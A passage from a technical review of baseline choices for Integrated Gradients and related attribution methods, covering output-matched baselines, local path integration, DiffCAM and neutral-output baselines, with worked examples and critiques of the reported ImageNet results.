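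The sign function causes a different failure. The floor moves a pixel in the direction $\mathrm{sgn}(x_i' - x_i)$, which is zero when the pixel equals the original, so the pixel does not move. The signed step usually separates the two values first, but not where the gradient is exactly zero, as it is for a pixel that affects no active unit. A step can also land a pixel exactly on its original value, because stored images have a limited number of brightness levels.

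Both faults are easy to repair by moving a pixel towards the middle of the range when it has no room on one side, or no side yet. There is always room in that direction as long as δ is at most half the range. The search would then have to check the logits again. The stopping rule in line 2 tests only the logits, so without a separate check the search can return a baseline that violates half of the definition.

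### The blur decides the signs

Once the floor has placed a pixel at least δ from its original value, a signed step smaller than δ cannot move it past that value. The step may bring the pixel closer, as it did for the first pixel in the table, but line 4 then moves it back. Except near the limits of the range, each pixel therefore stays on the side of its original value where the blur or the first step put it.

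The definition allows two people to report opposite signs for the same pixel, but if both start from the same blurred copy and use the same settings, they get the same baseline and the same signs. The signs then depend on local contrast. Blurring darkens a pixel that is brighter than its surroundings, so the input exceeds the baseline there, and a pixel darker than its surroundings gets the opposite sign. In the toy example, the bright pixel scored 0.3 and the dark one −0.3, although the network gives both a positive weight.

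The blur also affects the size of the scores by changing the distance between input and baseline, which Morasso and colleagues describe as a weight on the accumulated gradients. In a smooth area of sky, the blur might change a pixel from 0.70 to 0.69. With δ at 0.1, the floor moves it to 0.60, a difference of 0.1 from the input. At a sharp edge, the blur might change a pixel from 0.9 to 0.6, a difference of 0.3. If the network has the same average slope for both pixels and the search moves neither much further, the edge pixel scores three times as high.

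In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (the published version of *UNI*), Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) object that constant, averaged and blurred baselines introduce assumptions about colour, texture or frequency that don't come from the model. This objection applies to a search that starts from a blur to the extent that the blur remains in the final baseline. The floor guarantees some difference at pixels in smooth areas, which reduces the bias against those areas but doesn't remove the extra weight on edges.

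### From the baseline to the scores

Akhtar and Jalwana change IG in three ways. They take random points on the straight line from the baseline to the input instead of evenly spaced ones. At each point they test the sign and size of each pixel's gradient, and only gradients that pass count towards the score. Finally, they average the results over several baselines.

Random points give the right average in the long run but add noise. In the earlier example $F = |x_1| + x_2$, with the matched baseline $(-1, 2)$ and the input $(2, 1)$, the exact score of the first feature is 1. With 150 random points, the standard error is about 0.08 for the average slope and about 0.23 for the score. With 150 evenly spaced points, the error in the average slope is below 0.01.

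Akhtar and Jalwana test the gradients to select what they treat as valid path features. They argue that path methods applied to deep visual models can depart from the game-theoretic ideas behind the methods' axioms, and that a better way of integrating restores these ideas. In the game, players join one at a time, and each is credited with what it adds. On a path through image space, a pixel changes gradually from one value to another, and the network's response along the way may have little to do with the pixel becoming "present".

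To see what filtering does to completeness, let $v_i(\alpha)$ be 1 where feature $i$ passes the test and 0 where it fails. If failed points count as zeros, the scores add up to

$$F(x) - F(x') - \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \big(1 - v_i(\alpha)\big)\, \partial_i F(p_\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

The last term is the sum of the contributions the test removes. Completeness holds only if this sum is zero, either because every relevant gradient passes the test or because the removed contributions happen to cancel.

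In the example, a simple sign test might keep a point only if the gradient has the same sign there as at the input. It removes the first third of the line for the first feature, where the slope is −1, and nothing for the second:

| Treatment of the path | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All points count | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Failed points count as zero | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Average over the passing points only | 3 | −1 | 2 |

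The attributions for this matched baseline should sum to zero. The last row gives $(3, -1)$, which sums to 2 but matches what the weights of the input's own linear piece would give. So the filter can remove contamination from another piece, which equal outputs fail to prevent, but it gives up completeness. A user of this kind of filter must again choose between completeness and weak dependence.

A threshold on gradient size has a similar effect, even if each removed gradient is tiny. If 150,528 pixel values each lose a contribution of one millionth, all with the same sign, the sum changes by 0.15. Rescaling the scores could correct the sum for an ordinary baseline, but for an own-output match the correct total is zero, so rescaling would erase every score.

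A filter also breaks linearity, the rule that a feature's score in the sum of two models is the sum of its scores in each. Suppose the filter rejects negative slopes, and a feature has slope 2 in one model and −1 in the other. The filtered slopes are 2 and 0, which add up to 2, but the combined model has slope 1.

Other methods also alter the plain integral, and some of them preserve the total. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) as discarding the part of each path segment that does not align with the gradient. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the result as weighting by squared gradients and says it is less noisy than IG. IDGI divides the output change on each segment among the features in proportion to their squared gradients, so the shares still add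 up to the change. The same division would work with a matched baseline, where the changes on all the segments sum to zero.

The search has no random element, so the same start and settings always produce the same baseline. Averaging over three baselines therefore requires varying something, such as the width of the blur. If all the starts are blurs of the same image, the baselines will tend to lie on the same side of the input for most pixels. This prevents their scores from cancelling, but it also means the baselines sample only a small part of the level set.

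With a matched baseline, the positive and negative scores are equal in total size before any filtering, so a map of absolute values gives them equal prominence. In *Re-calibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues criticise path methods in general for relying on absolute scores, because this contradicts the premise that a larger score means a more relevant feature. The problem is unavoidable with a matched baseline, since dropping the negative scores would discard half of the attribution.

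### Adversarial Gradient Integration

Of the methods that Akhtar and Jalwana use for comparison, Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) has the most similar technique to theirs, but its aim is nearly the opposite. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* explains that AGI starts at the input and follows the steepest descent towards an image that the network assigns to another class. It adds up the gradients along the way and stops when it finds such an image or reaches a maximum number of steps.

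AGI's end point is a counterfactual, an image with a different prediction, while a matched baseline is meant to keep every logit the same as the input's. AGI also integrates along the curved path of its search. Akhtar and Jalwana instead use a straight line from the finished baseline to the input, so they measure gradients at points off the search path.

*IG2* builds its path by taking gradient steps from the input, which bring the network's internal representation closer to that of a chosen reference image. Akhtar and Jalwana's search goes in the opposite direction, starting from a blurred image and bringing the network's outputs closer to those for the input.

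*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) claims that adversarial examples remove the ambiguity of choosing a baseline for each task, because the model itself defines them. But searching for either an adversarial example or a matched baseline still involves choices. AGI needs a target class and a limit on the number of steps. Akhtar and Jalwana's search needs a blur, a step size, a tolerance and a difference floor, and in the two-pixel example its success depended only on the starting point.

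### The reported results

The main experiment used 2,500 ImageNet images, 150 steps and three matched baselines per image. Akhtar and Jalwana evaluated the attribution maps by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. A high value means that the network's output rises quickly when the evaluator adds the most important pixels first, and falls quickly when the evaluator removes them first. These are their results for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network:

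| Method | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|
| IG | 0.3711 |
| AGI | 0.3995 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.4004 |
| IG with an average-pixel baseline | 0.4653 |
| Akhtar and Jalwana's method | 0.5311 |

Their method scores 0.16 higher than IG, an improvement of 43 percent. The closest competitor is IG with the average pixel as its baseline. That change alone raises IG's score by 0.0942, more than three times the improvement from AGI or Expected Gradients. The fairest measure of what the new method adds is therefore its lead over IG with the average-pixel baseline, 0.0658 or about 14 percent.

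Akhtar and Jalwana also tested two other convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, and ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They report a consistent gain across datasets, models and measures, which makes it less likely that the ResNet-50 result is peculiar to one network. However, all three ImageNet networks use ReLU units, so they suit an argument about linear pieces. Results on these networks do not show how the method performs on vision transformers, which use smooth activation functions and do not divide the input space into exact linear pieces.

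The numbers can show which parts of the method produce the higher scores. Whether the metrics measure the quality of an explanation is a separate question, which applies to insertion and deletion and to alternatives such as Sensitivity-N, which compares the scores of groups of pixels with the effect of removing them.

### What the ablation isolates

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one component of a method to see how much it contributes. When Akhtar and Jalwana kept their integration scheme but used IG's baseline, the score was 0.3809. With one matched baseline it was 0.5254, and with three it was 0.5311. Together with the score for plain IG, these figures divide up the improvement of 0.16:

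| Change | Gain | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| New integration scheme, IG's baseline | 0.0098 | 6% |
| One matched baseline instead of IG's | 0.1445 | 90% |
| Three matched baselines instead of one | 0.0057 | 4% |

The choice of baseline clearly matters most. The random points and the gradient test add little when the baseline is IG's own, though they could add more with a matched one. Running plain IG with a matched baseline would show how much they add in that case. If plain IG scored about as well as the full method, users could drop the gradient test and keep completeness.

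The gain from extra baselines is small and may be noise. If the scores for individual images have a standard deviation of 0.25, the mean over 2,500 images has a standard error of 0.005, about the size of the gain. Comparing the scores image by image would be more precise, so the improvement may still be real, but it requires two more searches for each explanation. The gain may be small because the three baselines are much alike.

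The 90 percent figure does not isolate the effect of matching the output, because replacing IG's baseline with a matched one changes several things at once. The new baseline is specific to the image, starts as a blurred copy, differs from the input by about δ or more in most pixels, and gives nearly the same logits as the input. Any of these could produce the gain, and the average-pixel baseline achieves a large part of it without any matching.

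The main text of Akhtar and Jalwana's paper omits one control, which is to use the blurred copy itself as the baseline, without the search. There is good reason to expect a high score from it. In the DiffID comparison in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, a blurred copy improved on the black baseline 1.28 times as much as the mean colour did. If the same ratio held in Akhtar and Jalwana's test, plain IG with a blurred baseline would score about 0.49, and one matched baseline would then add about 0.03 to the score rather than 0.14. This is only a rough guess, because the two studies differ in network, images and measure.

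More recent evidence supports this. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) compares several path methods and finds that Blur-IG does best on insertion and deletion when pixels are ranked by the absolute value of their scores. Blur-IG replaces the straight line with a path of progressively less blurred copies of the image and does not match outputs. A method can evidently do well on these tests with blur alone, although a path through many levels of blur differs from a straight line from one blurred copy.

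Four runs on the same images would separate the causes. The first would use the blurred copy unchanged. The second would add the difference floor without matching the logits, and the third would match the logits without the floor. The fourth would keep the floor but take the same number of signed steps in random directions, to test whether it matters that the steps lead to the input's logits. If the full method scored well above all four, that would be much stronger evidence for output matching than the published ablation.

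### Replications and later comparisons

The published figures come from Akhtar and Jalwana's own experiments, and no independent replication is known. A replication would be useful, as the one for IDGI was. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) repeated the IDGI experiments and mostly confirmed the original claims, but it also found anomalies in some models and two errors in the original illustration of the method. Its experiments with Guided Integrated Gradients, a related method whose path depends on the gradients, produced very different maps on a GPU and a CPU. A search based on gradient signs could be similarly sensitive to hardware, because a rounding error that changes the sign of a tiny gradient moves that pixel a full step in the opposite direction.

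Later comparisons mostly cover other methods. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* measures where along the path each method's attribution accumulates, averaged over 100 validation images. For IG, Guided Integrated Gradients and Blur-IG, most of it accumulates early, while the path is still far from the input, and for Expected Gradients it accumulates almost evenly. The same measurement could reveal whether a matched baseline's path leaves the input's own linear piece. If the whole path lay in that piece, attribution would accumulate at a constant rate, so a strongly uneven curve would mean that the path had crossed into regions with different weights.

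## Choosing real inputs with similar outputs as references

Akhtar and Jalwana construct a matched baseline pixel by pixel. In their method, local path integration (LPI), Yang and colleagues, including Akhtar, instead search the training set for real images on which the network gives logits similar to the input's. They too want baselines that share the input's linear piece, and they call the images they choose references.

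### How local path integration works

Most of the computation happens once for each network, before anyone asks for an explanation:

1. Run the network on all the training images and store the logits. Yang and colleagues prefer logits to probabilities because logits vary more.
2. Divide the logit vectors into $n$ clusters with K-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest of $n$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments settle.
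3. Divide each cluster into $m$ sub-clusters in the same way. For each sub-cluster, keep the training image closest to the centre, and record what share of the cluster's images the sub-cluster contains.

To explain an image $x$, the user runs the network on it and finds the cluster to which its logits belong. The kept images $r_1, \dots, r_m$ of that cluster are the references, and their recorded shares $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are the weights. On the straight line from each reference to $x$, the user picks one random point and calculates the gradient there. The score of feature $i$ is

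$$\mathrm{LPI}_i(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j\,(x_i - r_{j,i})\; \partial_i F\big(r_j + \alpha_j (x - r_j)\big)$$

where each $\alpha_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues' own formula draws references in proportion to these shares and also multiplies by them. Either step alone gives the weighted average, but taken literally, both together would count large sub-clusters twice.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) formulates Expected Gradients for any background distribution of references and notes that the method becomes IG when the background is a single input. In these terms, LPI is Expected Gradients with the input's cluster as the background instead of the whole training set.

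Yang and colleagues used 9 clusters for the VGG-16 network and 7 for ResNet-34, with 20 references for each image they explained. After the one-time preparation, a user therefore needs to keep only the cluster centres and 180 images for VGG-16 or 140 for ResNet-34.

Sampling one random point per reference makes the scores noisy when the slope changes along the line. In the earlier example $F = |x_1| + x_2$, the exact score of $x_1$ with the matched baseline is 1, but a single random point gives either 3 or −3. Averaging over twenty such references would leave a standard error of about 0.63. Completeness therefore holds only on average, so it cannot be used to check a single run.

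### How local the references are

Yang and colleagues argue that a network learns to fit its training data, so its outputs on the training images are a sample of the distribution it has learned. A cluster of those outputs then represents a local part of that distribution, so references from the input's cluster come from the same part as the input.

The neighbourhoods are very large, however. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 9 clusters hold about 111 classes each on average, and 7 clusters hold about 143. Most references for a photograph of one dog breed could easily show other breeds or other animals. Their logits resemble the input's more than a random training image's do, but the logit for the explained class may still be much lower than the input's.

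Yang and colleagues treat the clusters as approximations to the network's linear pieces, but a large ReLU network has far more than nine pieces. Two images from a cluster that covers a hundred classes will almost certainly activate different units.

The argument also applies only to the two ends of each path. The midpoint between a reference and the input is an average of two photographs, which looks like a double exposure and is unlike anything in the training data. The path can also leave the cluster, because LPI follows a straight line in pixel space. A straight line in logit space between two members of a cluster would stay inside it, since clusters are convex there.

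### Three stored images

Suppose an image has three pixels and a network has two logits, $A = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ and $B = x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_3$. The input $(0.8, 0.5, 0.2)$ has logits $(4.4, 2.6)$, so the network predicts class A. Three stored images with similar logits serve as references. Because the network is linear, each pixel's score for A relative to a reference is its weight in A times the difference between its values in the input and the reference, wherever the random points fall.

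| Reference | Logits | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Score of $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) | (4.3, 2.5) | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) | (4.5, 2.7) | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) | (4.2, 2.4) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | (4.33, 2.53) | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |

The pixel with the largest weight, $x_1$, gets an average score of zero. Two references have values equally far above and below the input's, so their contributions cancel, and the third has the same value as the input. In a linear piece, averaging over references gives the same scores as using the average reference as a single baseline, here $(0.8, 0.47, 0.2)$. So a pixel scores zero whenever it has the average colour of the references, just as a black pixel does with a black baseline.

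The scores also depend on the composition of the data set. If the three images represent sub-clusters that make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the cluster, the weighted scores are $(0.08, -0.04, 0.02)$. The score of $x_2$ changes from positive to negative, although neither the network nor the input has changed.

Now suppose the cluster is broad enough to include a fourth image, $(0.2, 0.4, 0.9)$, with logits $(2.5, 4.6)$, which the network assigns to class B. The scores against this reference are $(2.4, 0.2, -0.7)$, and the unweighted average over all four references is $(0.6, 0.1, -0.175)$. The whole score of $x_1$ comes from the badly matched reference, because the other three still cancel. If real clusters behave similarly, an LPI map mostly reflects how the input differs from other classes in its cluster, and references with nearly equal outputs contribute little. The scores can then add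 up to a substantial total, whereas they would add up to zero if the references matched the input's own output exactly.

In their work on re-calibrating attributions, Yang and colleagues report that scores from several references often alternate in sign, even between neighbouring pixels in a fairly uniform region. Taking absolute values changes the ranking in the four-reference average, where $x_3$ has the lowest signed score but ranks above $x_2$ by absolute value. Yang and colleagues instead keep a point on the path only if the pixel's gradient and its difference from the input have the same sign, so only positive contributions remain. With the original three references and discarded scores counted as zeros, the averages become about $(0.13, 0.2, 0.03)$. Positive and negative scores no longer cancel, but the sum is 0.37 instead of the 0.07 that completeness requires.

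### Results on ImageNet

Yang and colleagues evaluated LPI on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. To keep computation similar across methods, they used 20 steps for IG and Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), and 20 references with one step each for Expected Gradients and LPI. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion |
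|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPI | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |
| AGI | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| IG | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| Random scores | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |

LPI is the best path method in every column, though its lead over AGI on VGG-16 insertion is only 0.003. The most informative comparison is with Expected Gradients, which also uses real images and the same integration scheme but takes its references from the whole training set. This makes it a cleaner test of the choice of baseline than Akhtar and Jalwana's ablation. Compared with Expected Gradients, LPI improves insertion by 0.044 on VGG-16 and 0.021 on ResNet-34, but it improves deletion by only 0.005 and 0.002.

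Yang and colleagues found that LPI with 5 references beat Expected Gradients with 20 on ResNet-34. They attribute this to the references coming from the input's neighbourhood, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of similar outputs. LPI also picks the image nearest the centre of each sub-cluster, so even a few references represent the varied contents of the cluster, whereas a few random images may not. This more representative sampling could also explain the result. To separate the two explanations, one could divide the whole training set into 20 sub-clusters and use one image from each, regardless of the input's logits.

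LPI's performance stayed fairly consistent when Yang and colleagues varied the number of neighbourhoods. If closer output matches caused the improvement, more and smaller clusters should help, at least until they became too small to supply varied references. The stable results are mild evidence against that explanation.

On ResNet-34, the plain gradient, which satisfies weak dependence exactly and needs no references, performs better overall than LPI, which was designed to approximate that property. The gradient's deletion score is 0.175, much better than LPI's 0.257, and its insertion score minus its deletion score is 0.312, against 0.290 for LPI. On VGG-16, LPI leads on the same difference, 0.312 to 0.214.

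A later test included LPI but does not settle what its output clusters add. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict a chosen class whenever a planted pattern appeared. Because the pattern causes the prediction, a good attribution should highlight it. Of the nine methods they compared, AGI and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, were best at locating important features. But they took LPI's references from "one central clustering" of the training set, apparently without dividing it by output first, and they left out Expected Gradients, the natural control.

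### Selection compared with optimisation

A baseline produced by gradient steps can match the logits through small, coordinated pixel changes unrelated to the content of the image. A reference selected from the training photographs avoids this weakness because the network produces its logits in the normal way. The network may still rely on the wrong features of the photograph, but that is a property of the network that an explanation should reveal.

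Selecting real images gives a looser output match than optimizing pixels. Akhtar and Jalwana can adjust pixels until the logits fall within a chosen tolerance, if the search succeeds. Selection is limited to the closest image in the collection, and LPI does not look for that image, since its references are spread across the whole cluster. A user could instead take the training images with the nearest logits, or weight stored images by how close their outputs are to the target. The scores would then sum to nearly zero.

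LPI also doesn't require a reference to differ from the input by a minimum amount at each pixel. If the pixel values of two images were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, they would differ by less than 0.1 at 19 percent of positions, or about 28,600 of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image. Photographs on white backgrounds would nearly match at many more. Using several references makes a pixel less likely to match all of them, but differences in opposite directions can still cancel in the average, as the small example shows. Requiring a minimum difference at every pixel would exclude practically every real image, so selecting real images cannot fully satisfy Akhtar and Jalwana's definition.

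Selecting a reference requires access to the training data, or at least to similar data, and one pass of the network over all of it. After that, finding an input's cluster takes almost no computation. Optimising a reference requires only the network and the input, but every new explanation needs its own search. *IG2* combines the two approaches, since it takes gradient steps toward a reference image that the user selects.

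### DiffCAM and groups that share a class

References can also share something other than an output. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares one target image with a group of reference images, which may come from the target's class or from other classes. The method extends class activation mapping, which explains convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces many channels, each a small map of where a learned feature appears in the image. Class activation methods compute a weighted sum of these maps. Grad-CAM, a common version, takes the weights from the gradient of the class score.

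DiffCAM instead takes the weights from the comparison. Let $z$ be the vector of channel averages for the target, $\hat z^{(j)}$ the same vector for reference $j$, and $\hat\mu$ the mean over the references. The channel weights are

$$w = S^{-1}(z - \hat\mu), \qquad S = \sum_j \big(\hat z^{(j)} - \hat\mu\big)\big(\hat z^{(j)} - \hat\mu\big)^{\top}$$

The matrix $S$ measures how much the references vary. The vector $w$ is the direction along which the target is furthest from the references' mean, relative to their spread. Li and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of $S$ to keep its inverse stable.

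For example, suppose four references have the channel averages $(3, 1)$, $(7, 1)$, $(5, 0)$ and $(5, 2)$. Their mean is $(5, 1)$, and $S$ has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A target at $(7, 3)$ exceeds the mean by 2 in both channels, which gives weights of $2/8 = 0.25$ and $2/2 = 1$. The second channel's weight is four times as large because the references vary less in that channel, so a difference of 2 is more unusual.

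Li and colleagues motivate DiffCAM with the example of a model that predicts whether students pass a language test and depends more on writing than on reading. One student writes as well as those who passed but reads poorly, and fails. A gradient-based method attributes the failure to writing, because the prediction is more sensitive to it. DiffCAM attributes the failure to reading, because that is where the student differs from those who passed.

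DiffCAM selects references by group, not by output, and the user chooses the group. It addresses why the image belongs to its class when the references are all other classes, or why it does not belong to one particular class when that class is the reference. The formula uses neither the prediction nor the classifier's final weights, so Li and colleagues can also apply it to networks trained on unlabelled images, which have no classes. For the same reason, its scores do not add up to any difference in output, and it can highlight a feature that the classifier ignores. In the example, if the output is just the first channel average and the target is moved to $(5, 3)$, the target's output is 5, the same as the group's average output, and the weights are $(0, 1)$. The map then shows only the second channel, which has no effect on the output.

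For their same-class maps, Li and colleagues used MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. They took zeros that a network had misclassified, mostly as sixes, and used the zeros in the training set as references. The maps highlight breaks in the loop and extra curves or dots, and Li and colleagues suspect that these oddities caused the errors. They don't test this, for example by repairing a broken loop and checking whether the network then predicts zero. They also give no measurements for these maps. Their numerical tests, such as finding signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays (where DiffCAM scores 0.492, Grad-CAM 0.467 and IG 0.317), concern differences between classes.

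The target and the references in these maps are all zeros, but the network classifies the target as a six and presumably classifies most of the training zeros correctly. The maps are therefore not examples of an own-output match. The comparison is used to find what separates inputs with different outputs, which is the opposite of what a matched baseline does.

One could give DiffCAM an output-matched group by choosing references with the same logits as the target. In the networks that Li and colleagues consider, the logits are $Wz + b$, where $z$ contains the channel averages and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the final layer. If all the logits match exactly, then $W(z - \hat\mu) = 0$, so the difference between the target and the group's mean has no effect on the logits. Such differences can easily exist in ResNet-50, which has 2,048 channels and 1,000 ImageNet logits, so the channel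 averages can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit.

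## Baselines matched to a neutral output

With a neutral output as the target, the scores again divide a total, which is the gap between the prediction and the neutral output. The size and sign of that gap depend on which output counts as neutral. Suppose a bank's fraud detector gives a transaction a fraud probability of 0.1. One transaction in a hundred is fraudulent, and the bank investigates every transaction with a predicted probability above 0.2. The table shows three candidates for the neutral output, with totals in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the two-class counterpart of a difference between logits.

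| Neutral output | Probability | Total to divide |
|---|---|---|
| Equal class probabilities | 0.5 | −2.20 |
| The bank's threshold | 0.2 | −0.81 |
| The frequency of fraud | 0.01 | 2.40 |

The scores explain why the transaction looks more suspicious than most when they are measured from the frequency of fraud, and why the bank takes no action on it when they are measured from the threshold. Researchers have proposed baselines for all three targets.

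### A threshold chosen by the user

In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) let the user set the neutral output. They call a value α neutral if the user's decision depends on whether the prediction lies above or below it, so a baseline with output α gives the user no reason to decide either way. They use this baseline to compute Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the features switch from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

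Even a single-layer network, which applies one activation function to one weighted sum, gives the output α for infinitely many inputs. Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice by using a single number $p$, between 0 and 1, to set every feature to a quantile of its own distribution. Features with positive weights get their $p$-quantile, the value below which a share $p$ of the data lies, and features with negative weights get their $(1-p)$-quantile. The output is lowest at $p = 0$ and highest at $p = 1$. If the activation function and the distributions are continuous, the output takes every value in between, so some $p$ gives α. The search, which uses no gradients, starts at $p = 0$ and raises $p$ in small steps until $|G(x) - \alpha|$, the distance between the network's output and the threshold, falls below a tolerance.

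For example, suppose a loan model's log-odds of approval are $3x_1 - x_2 - 2$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is debt, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The candidate baselines are the points $(p, 1-p)$, which have log-odds of $4p - 3$. An applicant at $(0.9, 0.5)$ has log-odds of 0.2, or an approval probability of 0.55. Because the log-odds are additive, each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's.

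| Approval threshold | Baseline | Score of income | Score of debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | (0.96, 0.04) | −0.19 | −0.46 | −0.65 |

The same income counts in the applicant's favor at the lenient bank and against them at the strict one. Both scores are correct because they explain different decisions.

Networks with hidden layers are harder, because the output no longer rises steadily with $p$. Izzo and colleagues treat every unit as a small single-layer network and work backwards from the output, finding the value that each unit has to receive from the layer below. This requires copying each unit once for every unit it feeds into. With one output and two hidden layers of 64 units, the procedure produces 4,096 baselines, and a third hidden layer of that size raises the number to 262,144. The method therefore extends to deeper networks,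 although Morasso and colleagues describe it as limited to single-layer ones, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. The result also can't be inspected as a single baseline, because different copies of the first-layer units receive different inputs and the original network accepts only one input at a time.

Izzo and colleagues tested the method with α at 0.5 on 100 synthetic data sets and on records of credit card clients, some of whom had defaulted. As they removed features, the absolute log-odds fell steadily to zero on all the data only with their baseline. The steady fall is more informative than the end point, which follows from the design if removed features take their baseline values, because a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero. They also replaced the features ranked as most important with their averages and retrained the network, expecting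 performance to drop more if the ranking was good. On the synthetic sets, averaging over baselines drawn from the data did best, ahead of the zero and neutral baselines. The neutral baseline did best on the credit data, which they had to cut from 29,351 records to a sample of roughly 300.

### Searches for maximum uncertainty

In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) looks for the input on which the network is least certain. Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities, and the baseline is the input that maximises it:

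$$x' = \arg\max_x \; -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(x) \ln p_c(x)$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$ and $C$ is the number of classes. Entropy reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, only when all the probabilities are equal. Tan finds the baseline by gradient ascent, once for each network, and uses it for every input. Many images can give nearly equal probabilities, so the starting image influences which of them the ascent reaches.

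Maximising entropy does not guarantee neutrality. Suppose the log-odds of a two-class network never fall below 1 for any valid input. The search then ends where they equal 1, at probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is still not neutral. Users should therefore compare the entropy the search reached with $\ln C$, the maximum for $C$ classes.

Tan first tried the idea on small artificial tables in which only some features determined the label, so the correct attribution was known. Among baselines with the same value in every feature, those with the highest output entropy gave IG scores closest to the correct ones. The MNIST digits have no known correct attribution, so Tan combined the maps from 17 explanation methods into a substitute. The best single-colour baseline was again near the entropy peak. In two networks whose peak was away from zero, the best baseline also shifted away from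 zero, though it matched the peak less closely. This suggests that a zero baseline often works because it happens to be near the point of greatest uncertainty.

The larger comparison gave mixed results. In this test, Tan replaces the pixels that have positive scores and records how much the network's uncertainty rises, so a larger rise is better.

| Network | Random map | Best other baseline | Maximum entropy, single colour | Maximum entropy, any image |
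|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.010 | 0.274 | 0.277 | 0.321 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.160 | 0.531 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.322 | 0.451 | 0.390 | 0.445 |

The unrestricted version clearly performs best on the simplest network but does worse than Gaussian noise on the largest. The test also favours it, because Tan replaces removed pixels with the maximum-entropy baseline and measures success by entropy. Since the method does not consistently perform best even under these conditions, the results give it only modest support.

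Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, start from a black image and change it as little as possible. They noticed that VGG19, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, does not treat black as "I don't know". It gives the class "matchstick" a probability of 0.076 and some classes only 0.00001, whereas equal probabilities would be 0.001. (The paper also prints 0.76 as the maximum, which conflicts with its figure for the top class.) They minimise

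$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_0$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is the distance between the output and equal probabilities, and $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the mean squared change in the pixels. The best results came from measuring the first distance by its largest component, with λ at 0.9.

The resulting image still looks black. Its pixels lie between −5.0 and 5.25 on a scale from 0 to 255, so some are slightly outside the valid range. Its class probabilities run from 0.0001 to 0.0036. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the logits now span about 3.6, down from about 8.9. That is a large improvement, but many applications use IG to explain logits, and the logits of two classes can still differ by about 3.6 at the baseline.

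The heatmaps hardly changed in the one photograph that Lerma and Lucas show, but their heatmap method works on a hidden layer with few positions, so it may miss finer differences. For IG on pixels, the new baseline would barely reduce the best-known fault of the black image. A black pixel in the photograph differs from the new baseline by at most 2 percent of the brightness range, so its score stays close to zero. Changes too small to see also removed most of the network's preference for "matchstick", which supports the warning that Sundararajan and colleagues gave in 2017.

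### The nearest neutral input

For two-class classifiers, Morasso and colleagues add two conditions to the requirement that the baseline lie on the decision boundary. It should also lie where the training data lie, and it should be the closest such point to the input being explained. Each input therefore gets its own baseline.

Their search can start from any sample. At each step, it picks a random training example of the class that the network currently considers less likely and moves part of the way towards it. The fraction is $|P - 0.5|$, where $P$ is the predicted probability, times a factor that can shrink over time. The search stops when $P$ is within a tolerance of 0.5. Repeating the search yields many boundary points, and the user picks the one nearest to the input. Since the steps lead towards real examples, the search tends to stay near the data. Morasso and colleagues show that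 the step size is zero only on the boundary, but this does not prove that the search reaches it. Without the shrinking factor, the search can jump back and forth across the boundary. If the factor shrinks too fast, the steps can become too small to reach it.

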